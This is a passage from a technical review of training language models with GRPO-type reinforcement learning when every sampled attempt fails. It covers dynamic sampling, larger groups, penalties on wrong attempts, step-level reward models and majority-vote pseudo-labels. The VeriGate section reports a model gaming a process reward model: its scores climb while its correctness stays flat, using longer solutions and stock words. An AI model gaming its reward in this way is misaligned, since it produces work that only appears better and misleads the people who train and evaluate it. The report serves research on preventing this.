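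Two other measurements count only the problems for which every attempt failed. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Train Less, Learn More*, found no correct attempt for more than 35% of problems during GRPO runs with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Qu and colleagues made 32 attempts per problem on DAPO-MATH-17K and found no correct attempt for more than half of the problems. With groups of 16, the share would on average be at least as high. They limited attempts to 16,000 tokens, which may have cut some short.

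Small training sets can run out of useful groups. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), researchers used GRPO to train a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The model learned nothing from 30 prompts but did learn from 1,000. The paper's proposed explanation is that training returned to each of the 30 prompts about 80 times, until most groups consisted of eight equally good answers. It does not report how many groups produced no update.

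### Do empty groups make the trained model worse?

Runs with more empty groups tend to produce weaker models. Across 245 combinations of model size, problem difficulty and group size, He and colleagues found a correlation of −0.785 between the share of empty groups in the first 100 steps and final accuracy on a MATH test set. Zhang, Han and colleagues compared two versions of GRPO at a series of checkpoints and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct attempt and the relative test score.

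These correlations are a useful warning sign but weak evidence about cause. A small model fails more groups, and it would score lower on the test even if empty groups did no harm. Successive checkpoints of one run also aren't independent measurements. When He and colleagues varied only the randomness of the sampling, the share of empty groups fell steadily from 46% at the lowest setting to 8% at the highest, but accuracy peaked at a moderate setting. Random enough sampling will produce mixed groups, but the extra randomness also makes the solutions worse.

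Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, describe a run in which performance collapsed as successes became rare. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on written solutions to programming problems, for between one and 5.8 passes through the data, and then trained each version with GRPO in groups of eight. Longer fine-tuning raised the pass rate before GRPO from 15.1% to 18.7%, but lowered the best pass@10 reached during GRPO from 0.81 to 0.48. The longest fine-tuning had made the model's outputs much less varied, and in one run its pass rate dropped to 8.5% after 50 steps of GRPO and 2.0% after 200.

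Once the pass rate falls below 8.3%, all eight attempts fail in more than half of groups, and at 2.0% the share is 85%. Aphale and Liu argue that this deprives the model of the signal it would need to recover. It happened even though they had kept only problems that a moderately fine-tuned version of the model solved between one and 14 times in 16 attempts.

A lack of updates can explain why the model failed to recover, but not why its pass rate fell in the first place. Aphale and Liu attribute part of the later decline to leftover momentum and weight decay. The few remaining mixed groups could also have pushed the model in a bad direction, because they were the only source of new updates. A second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, started from pass rates above 35% and showed no such decline. This fits the account, though the two models differ in much more than their pass rates.

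### DAPO's dynamic sampling

*DAPO* deals with empty groups by replacing them. Its developers call the procedure dynamic sampling, and it works as follows.

1. The training program draws a batch of problems and samples a group of attempts at each, 16 in *DAPO*'s own runs.
2. The verifier scores the attempts.
3. The program discards every group with no correct attempts or only correct ones, and puts the mixed groups in a buffer.
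4. If the buffer holds fewer groups than the target, the program draws more problems and repeats the first three steps with the same model.
5. Once the buffer is full, the program computes the advantages and updates the model.

In the training set above, half the problems have a pass rate of 0.9 and half have a pass rate of 0.01. If each update is meant to use 512 groups of eight attempts, plain GRPO samples 512 groups, of which only about 166 are mixed. The other groups contribute nothing, so if the update averages over all 512, it shrinks to about a third of the size it would have with 512 mixed groups. It is also noisier because it rests on fewer problems. With dynamic sampling, the program samples about 1,580 groups, discards about 730 all-wrong and 340 all-correct ones, and updates the model on the 512 mixed groups.

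*DAPO* tested the procedure on Qwen2.5-32B, scoring the model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 30-problem competition. Plain GRPO reached 30%. Four other changes, mainly to the treatment of long attempts and the limits on each update, raised the score to 42%. Dynamic sampling then raised it to 50%, the largest gain from any single change. However, that gain amounts to two or three problems on one exam, and because dynamic sampling was added last, the result doesn't show how much it would have improved plain GRPO.

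The model also needed fewer updates to reach a given score, and *DAPO* reports that total training time barely changed despite the extra sampling. When a system samples many attempts at once and waits for all of them, the longest attempts take up most of the time, so the total time grows more slowly than the number of attempts, though the extra attempts still use computing power.

Smaller experiments found weaker effects. He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in three ways and tested it on MATH. Plain GRPO scored 65.0%. Discarding the empty groups without replacing them gave 67.1%, and dynamic sampling gave 68.3% but needed 1.8 times as many attempts. Scores varied by about 1.5 points between repeated runs, so the 1.2-point difference between the last two methods is within the noise. Because these runs had no KL penalty, discarding empty groups can change the size of an update but not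 its direction. Some of the benefit usually credited to dynamic sampling may therefore come from larger updates.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that, with groups of eight, the procedure took substantially more computation and did not improve accuracy. The paper suggests that the procedure may remove the correct attempts at a problem and leave only bad ones to compare. That doesn't fit the rule in *DAPO*, which keeps or discards each group as a whole. The negative result may still be sound, or it may come from a different implementation.

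### What dynamic sampling leaves unsolved

Dynamic sampling fills each batch with groups the model can learn from, but it doesn't help the model solve a problem it keeps failing. In the example, hard problems make up half of the training set but only 12% of the mixed groups, and dynamic sampling collects more groups without changing that share. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) likewise argues that a fixed group size almost guarantees that the hardest problems will be thrown out, so training concentrates on problems of medium difficulty.

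*DAPO* justifies the filter with the example of all-correct groups, where discarding makes sense because the model has already learned the problem. Applied to an all-wrong group, the same rule removes a problem that the model still needs to learn. The removal is temporary, because the problem stays in the training set. If training on other problems raises its pass rate, it can produce a mixed group the next time the program draws it.

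The program also has to generate the failed attempts before it can identify them. In the example, about 5,800 of the 12,700 attempts behind each update belong to all-wrong groups. If a share s of groups is empty, the program needs 1/(1 − s) times as many groups to fill the batch, or about three times as many here. Hard problems tend to take even more compute than these counts indicate, because failing attempts are often long.

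An alternative is to use those attempts more selectively, as Zhang and colleagues propose in *Train Less, Learn More*. The model first makes eight attempts at each problem. Problems with no success then get two more at a time, until one succeeds or the budget runs out. This raised the share of problems with at least one correct attempt by 26%. The full method matched GRPO's accuracy with about 48% less computation, but most of the saving came from another part, which updates the model on fewer than five attempts per problem instead of 16.

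*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps dynamic sampling and gives rare correct attempts at hard problems even more weight than GRPO does. That might speed up learning once the model succeeds, but it can't make the first success more likely.

### Larger groups

The most direct way to get fewer all-wrong groups is to sample more attempts at each problem. A group of G attempts is mixed unless all are right, which has probability p^G, or all are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a mixed group is therefore

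1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

The table gives this chance, followed in brackets by the average number of attempts the model must make for each mixed group.

| Pass rate p | G = 8 | G = 64 | G = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% (14) | 99.9% (64) | 100% (256) |
| 0.01 | 7.7% (104) | 47% (135) | 92% (277) |
| 0.001 | 0.8% (1,004) | 6.2% (1,032) | 23% (1,133) |

Larger groups make the model much more likely to learn something from a given hard problem in a given step, but they don't reduce the average number of attempts per success. At a pass rate of 0.001, that number is about 1,000, whether the model makes the attempts in one step or over 125 visits to the problem in groups of eight. Nearly all of those visits produce no update, and few training runs return to a problem that often.

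A larger group also gives a better estimate of the update once it contains a success. Bay and Yearick calculate how close a group of a given size comes, on average, to the update from unlimited attempts. For a problem the model solves half the time, 11 attempts reach 95% of that update's size. For a problem it solves 5% of the time, reaching 95% takes 69 attempts, and a group of eight reaches only 54%. A fixed group size therefore uses too many attempts on problems of medium difficulty and too few on hard ones.

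In experiments, larger groups help, but the gains soon level off. When He and colleagues raised the group size from two to eight, the share of empty groups fell from 52% to 20%, with little improvement beyond six. *Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization* (2026) tests image-reasoning models trained with a method based on *DAPO*. On MathVerse, one of its five benchmarks, the score rose from 48.7 with two attempts to 51.9 with eight, and was still 51.9 with 32.

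Large groups may still help with unsolved problems despite these results. The benchmarks measure average accuracy, which depends mostly on easy and medium problems, where eight attempts usually include both successes and failures. For a problem with a pass rate of 0.001, going from eight attempts to 32 raises the chance of at least one success only from 0.8% to 3.2%, which is too small an increase to show up in an average.

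For such problems, the groups needed soon become too large to be practical. In *CoScale-RL*, Chen, Gao and Wu (2026) estimate that a stable update at a pass rate of 0.001 may take 10,000 attempts or more, of which about ten would succeed. For hard problems, they recommend large groups only when the pass rate is at least 5%. Below that, they leave the problem out of reinforcement learning, fine-tune the model on several written solutions to it, and return the problem to training once the model solves it often enough.

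## Learning from wrong attempts alone

When all eight attempts at 17 × 24 fail, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, even though the verifier has shown that 308 and 398 are wrong. The most direct way to use this information is to make the failed attempts less probable. How much that helps depends on which other attempts become more probable as a result.

### Where the freed probability goes

Suppose a model gives three wrong answers probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.19, and the right answer 0.01. If training removes the first wrong answer completely and rescales the other probabilities to add up to 1, the right answer rises only to 0.02. The remaining wrong answers rise to 0.60 and 0.38, receiving 98% of the freed probability. The chance of at least one success in the next eight attempts rises from 8% to 15%.

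The same limit holds for any model. The probabilities of all possible attempts add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the pushes from all attempts (the gradients of their log-probabilities) average zero:

p × (average push of correct attempts) + (1 − p) × (average push of wrong attempts) = 0.

Moving the model away from a wrong attempt therefore has, on average, the same effect as moving it towards a correct one, scaled by p / (1 − p), where p is the pass rate. At a pass rate of 0.5, the two effects are equal. At 0.01, one correct attempt has as much effect as 99 wrong ones, and at zero the effects of wrong attempts cancel out on average.

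That average also hides pushes in opposite directions. Treat the answer as one choice among the four, with an adjustable score for each. A penalty on one answer lowers its score and, as Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, show, raises the other scores in proportion to their current probabilities. Likely answers therefore gain most. If the penalised answer has probability w, a small step of size η changes the right answer's probability by a fraction of about

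η × (p + w − S),

where S is the sum of the squares of all four probabilities, here 0.376. The table uses η = 0.01.

| Penalised answer | Relative change in the right answer's probability |
|---|---|
| First wrong answer (0.50) | +0.13% |
| Second wrong answer (0.30) | −0.07% |
| Third wrong answer (0.19) | −0.18% |
| Average, weighted by how often the model gives each | +0.01% |

Only the penalty on the most common wrong answer helps. Penalizing the other two makes that answer more likely and the right answer less likely. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves a similar result for single tokens and proposes extra-strong penalties only where the sampled token was the model's most likely choice. *BroRL* (2025) adds that penalties can lower the total probability of correct tokens when unsampled wrong tokens hold most of the remaining probability.

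Penalties can still work well when the pass rate is high. Zhu and colleagues sampled eight attempts per problem from MATH and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on only the wrong ones. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pass@k rose at every k up to 256 and often matched or exceeded GRPO's. Qwen3-4B has a "thinking" mode for long reasoning, which the researchers switched off. Training on failures alone raised its accuracy on the MATH test to 94.0%, compared with 93.9% for GRPO and 94.5% for the untrained model with thinking switched on. The training thus brought out an ability the model already had, and Zhu and colleagues describe the effect as refining existing knowledge. Many of the wrong attempts also came from groups that included correct ones. In those groups, the right answer was probable enough to gain much of the probability removed from wrong answers, which is usually not the case for problems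 where every attempt is wrong.

### Penalties shaped by entropy

Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, apply penalties to all-wrong groups in a method called RL-ZVP. Mixed groups get the usual GRPO advantages. In an all-wrong group, the token at position t gets

A = −α × (H_max − H_t).

H_t is the entropy at that position, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token:

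H_t = −Σ q log q, over all possible next tokens,

where q is the probability of each token. It is 0 when the model is certain and 0.69 when it is split evenly between two tokens. H_max is the highest entropy anywhere in the attempt, and α is a constant, set to 0.1. All-correct groups get a positive advantage of α × H_t.

The most uncertain token in a failed attempt gets no penalty, and the most certain tokens get the largest. The reasoning is that uncertain tokens often start an approach, such as splitting 17 × 24 into 17 × 20 and 17 × 4. A failed attempt is weak evidence against the approach, and a heavy penalty might stop the model from trying it again.

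However, entropy measures uncertainty, not error. Suppose entropy is 1.5 where the model decides how to split the product, 0.1 where it writes the correct "68", and 0.5 where it writes the wrong "308". The advantages are then 0, −0.14 and −0.10, so the correct number gets a larger penalty than the wrong one.

Le and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH and Qwen3-8B-Base on DAPO-MATH-17K. About 30% to 99% of the groups in a batch were empty. The table gives the average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and, in brackets, the number of attempts relative to GRPO.

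| Method | 1.7B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.1% (1.0) | 49.9% (1.0) |
| Dynamic sampling, about the same attempts | 30.6% (1.0) | 35.1% (1.5) |
| Dynamic sampling, same number of updates | 32.9% (2.5) | 49.6% (5.3) |
| RL-ZVP | 33.9% (1.0) | 55.1% (1.0) |

RL-ZVP beat GRPO by 2.8 and 5.2 points, and it beat dynamic sampling even when that method used several times as many attempts. The comparison at similar numbers of attempts is less informative for the larger model, which solved only about 2% of the problems per batch at first. As a result, dynamic sampling used nearly all its attempts searching for mixed groups and made 32 updates, while RL-ZVP made 1,056.

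Le and colleagues switched off parts of the method for the smaller model and measured average accuracy on three benchmarks. Using all-wrong groups alone added 0.5 points to GRPO's 46.8%, using all-correct groups alone added 1.0, and using both added 3.1. The paper doesn't explain why the combined gain is so much larger than the two separate gains added together. Replacing the entropy formula with a fixed reward or penalty cut the gain to 0.1 points. Halving α from 0.1 to 0.05 removed the gain, and tripling it to 0.3 left the model worse than with GRPO. These large swings suggest that the method is fragile, or that scores vary a lot between runs.

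Failures may have mattered more for the larger model, because every attempt was wrong in nearly all of its early groups. During the first 200 updates, GRPO's accuracy dropped sharply while RL-ZVP's rose steadily. The researchers did not repeat the breakdown for the larger model.

Other groups later found smaller gains. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) added RL-ZVP to a GRPO setup for Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, and scores rose by 0.1 to 0.3 points. In *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026), entropy-based shaping raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K from 77.6% to 78.6% over three runs, with a spread of 0.5 to 0.8 points. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) trained only on groups with no GRPO signal and compared RL-ZVP with a method that estimates whether each token is correct. The second method did 3.2% better on average,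 which fits the objection that entropy gives little information about where the error lies.

Other formulas weight whole attempts. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) penalises a wrong attempt more when the model is more confident in it. The penalty is proportional to m / (γ − m), where m is the geometric mean of the attempt's token probabilities and γ is a constant. With γ = 1 and attempts of equal length, an attempt with m = 0.9 gets nine times the penalty of one with m = 0.5. *COPO*, by Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), compares each problem's average score with the rest of the batch, so every attempt in an all-wrong group gets the same negative advantage. COPO gives this comparison the most weight when the attempts agree on one answer. In the four-answer example, both rules put more of the penalty on the most common wrong answer, which is the only one worth penalising.

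### When penalties lower the probability of correct solutions

A failed attempt can contain a lot of correct work. The attempt that ends in 308 correctly computes 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, and a correct solution needs both lines. Penalizing the whole attempt makes those lines less probable.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured this effect in small models. They made one GRPO update on a single problem, recorded how the log-probability of its correct attempts changed, then reset the model and moved to the next problem. The log-probability barely rose for many problems, and fell for some. When they removed the penalties and kept only the rewards, it rose much more for most of the affected problems. The smallest rises occurred where the wrong attempts were nearly right, or had the right answer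 in the wrong format.

*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) reports the same problem in models that use search tools. According to its analysis, the problem gets worse when a wrong attempt is similar to a correct one or has a low probability. The effect of low probability is consistent with the four-answer example, where penalizing the least common wrong answer did the most harm.

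Removing all penalties from GRPO lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average on five benchmarks from 41.1% to 39.8%. Deng and colleagues instead reduced the penalty on tokens whose internal representations in the model resembled those of correct attempts. This raised the average to 41.9%, and other small models gained about 1 to 2.4 points.

These experiments used only mixed groups, and the remedy can't be used on an all-wrong group because it needs at least one correct attempt for comparison. An all-wrong group also has no reward to restore the probability of "17 × 4 = 68" after a penalty lowers it, so the side effect could well be worse there, although Deng and colleagues did not test this.

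### Scoring the steps

A trainer who knew which step was wrong could penalise only that step. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) gets this information from a process reward model, a second model trained to judge individual steps of a solution. It uses the process reward model only when every attempt in a group has failed. If a group has both correct and incorrect attempts, it relies on the verifier instead.

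The program splits each attempt into steps, and the process reward model scores them. The program then adds each step's score to the scores of all later steps in the same attempt, so that the step gets credit for what it leads to. From each sum, it subtracts the average of the sums over the whole group, then divides by their standard deviation. The example below uses invented scores for a group of two failed attempts.

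| Step | Score | Sum from here on | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt: 17 × 20 = 340 | 0.9 | 1.9 | +1.42 |
| 17 × 4 = 68 | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.03 |
| 340 + 68 = 308 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.48 |
| Second attempt: 17 × 20 = 340 | 0.9 | 1.7 | +1.10 |
| 17 × 4 = 58 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.35 |
| 340 + 58 = 398 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.67 |

The update makes the correct first step more probable and the dropped carry much less probable. A single score for the whole attempt could not do both. However, the sums are flawed because early steps have more scores ahead of them, so their sums are higher whatever their quality. In the second attempt, the correct final addition gets a larger penalty than the multiplication error before it.

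When trained on MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct averaged 24.8% accuracy on six benchmarks with GRPO and 27.8% with VeriGate. The 7B model averaged 42.0% with GRPO and 43.6% with VeriGate. Agrawal and colleagues report these gains as about 20% and 12%, which are averages of relative improvements. The 7B model's largest relative improvement, 50% on AIME, amounts to one more problem out of 30. Dr. GRPO, which uses no process reward model, averaged 26.6% with the smaller model.

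In another experiment, the smaller model trained only on 2,969 MATH problems that it had still failed after one pass of GRPO. It then averaged 24.7% on the benchmarks with VeriGate and 14.9% with GRPO. But the verifier's scores on the training problems stayed close to zero under every method. The model seems to have learned something generally useful from the step scores without learning to solve the problems it trained on.

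The main risk is that the model learns to raise the process reward model's scores without getting more answers right. When Agrawal and colleagues replaced the verifier with the product of the step scores, those scores climbed while correctness stayed flat, and average accuracy on the benchmarks was only 10.0%. The solutions that exploited the reward model were longer, had more steps and overused certain stock words. Accuracy recovered to 26.7% when the same crude score was used only for groups in which every attempt was wrong, so most of the protection comes from having the verifier score the mixed groups.

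A comparison with an independent process reward model, Math-Shepherd, shows how far the exploitation went.

| Training signal | Score from the model used in training | Score from Math-Shepherd | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of step scores | 0.51 | 0.03 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.6% |

The independent judge rated VeriGate's solutions higher, though they were correct no more often. The method also relies on step scores most on hard problems, where the scores are less reliable. Agrawal and colleagues found that step scores matched correctness fairly well on MATH problems but poorly on the harder DAPO-MATH-17K, where many correct solutions got low scores. *RLVP* (2026) similarly warns about learned step scores in general and argues for penalties that a program can verify.

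Dividing by the standard deviation adds to the danger because it magnifies even trivial differences. If seven wrong attempts score 0 and the eighth scores −0.001 for being slightly longer, GRPO gives the eighth an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it were the only failure in the group. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) found that graded penalties on the length of wrong answers destabilised training, and attributed part of the instability to explosive updates from all-wrong groups.

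### Preferring one wrong answer to another

In an earlier paper, *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) sampled complete answers, threw away the correct ones and had language models judge which of two wrong answers was less wrong. They then trained Llama3-8B on the resulting pairs with DPO.

Some tasks have a natural measure of how close a wrong answer is to a correct one. If the shortest path through a network has length 5, a path of length 8 is closer than one of length 11. A biography can have more or fewer true statements, and a puzzle with three blanks can have one or two filled correctly. In arithmetic, numerical distance is a poor measure of how wrong an attempt was. If the correct answer is 408, then 398 is ten times closer than 308, but each comes from a single slip.

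Even where a measure existed, the models' rankings agreed with it only 55.3% of the time on average, and 52.2% on commonsense questions, compared with 50% for guessing. Preferring the longer answer did slightly worse than guessing. The best method had GPT-4o score each answer and kept only the 10% of pairs with the widest score gaps, which raised agreement to 70.9%. GPT-4o was much less accurate on its own answers than on those of weaker models, which is a bad sign for a model that must learn from its own failures. Most such rankings are therefore little better than guessing unless the score gap is wide and a capable outside judge does the scoring.

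Training on the pairs still raised Llama3-8B's accuracy by an average of 4.5 points over four tasks. On the shortest-path task, accuracy rose from 14% to as much as 30%. But better rankings did not lead to more correct answers, as pairs ranked by the true path lengths raised accuracy only to 18–23%. Part of the gain may have come from something other than the ranking, and part may be chance, because each task had roughly 60 test questions or fewer. Training on pairs of a right and a wrong answer raised accuracy by up to 13.4 points on average, so the method is useful mainly when no correct answer is available.

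### Showing the model its earlier mistakes

Penalizing or ranking wrong attempts doesn't give the model a correct one to imitate. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice*, by Tang, Huang and colleagues (2025), presents LTE (learning from trial and error), a method that uses the wrong attempts to find a correct one.

1. The model makes eight attempts at a problem, and all of them fail.
2. The program collects the wrong final answers and adds them to the prompt, with an instruction to avoid them. If some attempts ran out of space, it also asks for concise reasoning.
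3. The model makes eight more attempts with this prompt.
4. Any correct attempts replace randomly chosen failures in the original group, which then becomes a mixed group.
5. The program updates the model as if it had solved the problem without the list, with a correction for the difference in probability between the two prompts.

The four-answer example shows why this could work better than a penalty. About three-quarters of all-wrong groups of eight would contain all three wrong answers. A model that avoided everything on the list would have only the right answer left, whereas a penalty on one wrong answer mostly shifts probability to the other two. Real problems have far more possible wrong answers, and a model told that 308 is wrong still has to find the missing carry. The list also makes guessing easier, because ruling out three options on a four-option question reveals the right one,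 and the update would reward whatever reasoning came with that answer.

Tang and colleagues compared LTE with GRPO and with a version that made eight extra attempts without the list. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks, all run without the list. For pass@k, k was 4 or 16, depending on the benchmark.

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base: accuracy | pass@k | Qwen3-8B-Base: accuracy | pass@k |
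|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.8% | 50.5% | 44.0% | 56.8% |
| Extra attempts, no list | 36.5% | 50.7% | 41.7% | 56.7% |
| LTE | 39.6% | 55.6% | 49.0% | 66.8% |

Extra attempts alone made little consistent difference, as one would expect if most of the failed problems had very low pass rates. The list of wrong answers contributed more to LTE's gain than the request for concise reasoning did. Removing only the list lowered the 8B model's accuracy by 4.5 points, while removing only the request lowered it by 1.8. During training of the 4B model, the number of problems with no correct attempt stopped falling after about 150 updates with GRPO but kept falling with LTE.

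LTE took 20% to 29% longer to train than GRPO. When Tang and colleagues stopped it early to match GRPO's training time, the 8B model still reached 48.6%. The extra-attempts version scored 2.3 points below GRPO on the same model for no obvious reason, so differences of two or three points may be noise, but LTE's five-point lead is less likely to be.

The method needs answers short enough to list. Failed computer programs and long exchanges with software tools have no such answers, so Tang and colleagues suggest using summaries of the failed attempts instead. *Learning from Failures* (2026) puts whole failed attempts in the prompt and trains the model to correct them. It controls the mix of failed and successful attempts so that the failures do not degrade the model. In both methods, failures give the model less information than a hint from a correct solution would.

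## Test-time reinforcement learning: voting when the most common answer is wrong

The sections so far assume a trusted reference answer for checking each attempt. Many problems have no reference answer, because nobody has written it down or nobody knows it. A training program can then use the most common answer among the attempts as a substitute, called a pseudo-label, but this is always wrong when every attempt is wrong.

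### Voting in place of a reference answer

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on test questions without using the answers, hence the name test-time reinforcement learning. The model makes 64 attempts at each question. The program takes the most common final answer as the pseudo-label, scores attempts that match it 1 and all others 0, and uses 32 of the attempts for an ordinary GRPO update.

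Test-time reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On MATH-500, training on the correct answers to the same questions did only slightly better.

Gains were smaller on hard problems. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each difficulty level separately, accuracy rose by 45 points on level 1 and by 17 on level 5. The model had started at 25.9% on level 1, barely above its 22.3% on level 5, so something other than difficulty must have lowered its accuracy on the easy problems. Its level-1 solutions shrank from about 2,300 tokens to about 600 during training. Quite possibly the untrained model often rambled or never stated a clear answer, and voting can correct that without requiring any knowledge of mathematics.

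Suppose eight attempts at 17 × 24 all miss the true answer, 408. Three give 308, two give 398, and the other three give 418, 428 and 508. The vote makes 308 the pseudo-label.

| Attempts | Score from the vote | Score from the true answer | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three ending in 308 | 1 | 0 | +1.29 | 0 |
| Five others | 0 | 0 | −0.77 | 0 |

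Five of the eight scores are right even though the label is wrong. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and use it to explain why TTRL works on hard problems. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the vote found the right answer to only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the attempts got the right score. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that its most common answer made up just 16.6% of its attempts. As a result, few attempts matched a wrong label.

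That argument leaves out how GRPO uses the scores. This group would give no update if it were scored against the true answer, but the vote makes the five correctly scored attempts less probable and the three that dropped the carry more probable. Scattered answers make more of the scores correct but don't improve the update. If all eight answers differed and the program picked one of them as the label, seven scores would be right, but the eighth attempt would get an advantage of +2.65 for a wrong answer.

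### How often the vote is wrong

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, report voting accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Base on several sets of problems.

| Problems | Attempts per vote | Wrong votes |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64 | 25% |
| Level 5 of MATH-500 | 64 | 49% |
| DeepScaleR, a training set of 29,000 problems | 16 | 66% |

Formatting accounts for part of the last figure, since a third of those attempts had no final answer that the program could read.

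The majority vote can be wrong even when some attempts are right. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) examines how to choose among finished answers, not how to train on them, but its counts apply here too. Three models answered 150 questions 16 times each, and the vote was right in 78.4% of cases. When the vote was wrong, at least one of the 16 attempts was right 43% of the time. In the other 57% of these cases, every attempt was wrong, so no rule for choosing among them could have found the right label.

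Taking more attempts makes the majority vote more likely to be right when the model's most probable answer is right, and less likely when it is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates votes that go wrong because the model's most probable answer is wrong from votes that go wrong by chance in a small sample. Extra attempts reduce only the chance errors. Suppose the right answer is 408, and a model answers 308 with probability 0.6 and 408 with probability 0.4. A vote among eight attempts picks 408 about 29% of the time, if ties are broken at random. With 64 attempts, this falls to about 5%.

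### The feedback loop

Each update makes the majority answer more probable, and the next vote comes from the updated model. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out how far one update can go. They assume that it seeks the highest value of

average reward − β × (distance from the current model),

where the distance is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and β sets its weight. At the best point, shifting a little probability from one attempt to another gains nothing. This requires

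r − β log(π_new / π_old)

to be the same for every attempt, where r is the attempt's reward and π_old and π_new are its probabilities before and after the update. Solving for π_new gives

π_new = π_old × e^(r/β) / Z,

where Z rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Attempts that match the majority have r = 1, so their probability grows by a factor of e^(1/β) relative to all the others. If m is the total probability of the majority answer, then

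m_new / (1 − m_new) = e^(1/β) × m / (1 − m).

The ratio m / (1 − m) is the odds of the majority answer. A real update goes only part of the way to the optimum, so it can multiply these odds by at most e^(1/β).

Suppose 308 starts at 40%, the right answer, 408, starts at 10%, and β is set so that e^(1/β) = 2. A full update doubles the odds of 308 from 2:3 to 4:3, raising its probability to 57%. The table shows further updates and adds two slower versions.

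| Updates | 308, full steps | 408, full steps | 308, half steps | 308, ever smaller steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 57% | 7.1% | 49% | 45% |
| 2 | 73% | 4.5% | 57% | 47.5% |
| 5 | 96% | 0.7% | 78% | 49.7% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.02% | 94% | 49.99% |

As the model answers 308 more often, it gives the right answer proportionally less often. After five full steps, its pass rate is below 1%, and nearly every group of attempts is all wrong on a problem it could sometimes solve at first.

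He and colleagues state as a theorem that if the majority answer never changes and its probability rises at every update, that probability converges to 1 and its distance from 1 shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) each time. The last column of the table is a counterexample. The probability of 308 rises by five points, then two and a half, and so on, so it rises at every update but never passes 50%.

The proof in the paper's appendix uses a stronger assumption, that every update covers at least some fixed fraction of the way to the best point. Under that assumption the majority does converge to certainty. (One inequality in the proof points the wrong way, but the conclusion survives, because the majority's probability never drops below its starting value and this guarantees a minimum amount of progress.) The stated rate holds only for full steps. If each update covers a fraction η of the way,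 the remaining distance eventually shrinks by a factor of

1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β)).

In the example, this is 0.75 for half steps, compared with 0.5 for full ones.

The theorem is also a poor guide to how long the process takes in practice. With the weight of 0.04 that *DeepSeekMath* used for its KL penalty, e^(1/β) is about 72 billion, so the limit would allow near-certainty after a single update, but the real pace depends on the size of the steps. The derivation also measures distance from the current model, which changes at every update, whereas a KL penalty usually pulls towards a fixed earlier model. If the example used a fixed model, the probability of 308 would stop rising at 57%. At a weight of 0.04, it would stop so close to 100% that the penalty would offer no real protection.

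Measurements confirm that the majority answer becomes more common. He and colleagues trained on each of four problems separately, with 1,024 attempts per update. The majority answer's share rose at each of the first ten steps, and it went from between 7% and 15% at the first step to more than 98% at the fiftieth. No other answer took over in any of the four cases. But chance rarely changes which answer wins a vote among 1,024 attempts, and it can do so more often in groups of eight.

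### When a wrong majority locks in

In small groups, luck can decide which of two close answers wins. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, analyse multiple-choice questions on which the model answers with a single token. Whichever answer leads in a sampled group gets the reward, so an early run of lucky votes can put the runner-up ahead, and training then widens its lead. If each answer has its own adjustable score, the runner-up wins with a probability of about

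P(Z > gap / (s√η)).

Z is a standard normal random variable, the gap is the initial difference between the scores of the two leading answers, η is the step size, and s measures the noise in the votes. In one simulated question with groups of eight, the runner-up won 30% of the time. According to the formula, doubling the gap would cut that to about 15% and quadrupling it to about 2%. Smaller steps also make the initial leader more likely to win, whether it is right or wrong. If the correct answer starts at 10% and a wrong one at 40%, the correct answer has practically no chance of winning.

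After that early stage, the outcome hardly changes. Hwang and colleagues counted a question as decided once one answer reached 95%. They kept training on 1,792 decided questions, and no other answer overtook the winner on any of them. The pattern may be less simple for problems that need long reasoning. Even on these short questions, updates to the other answer options affected the competition between the two leading answers, so the researchers needed a more complicated formula for real networks.

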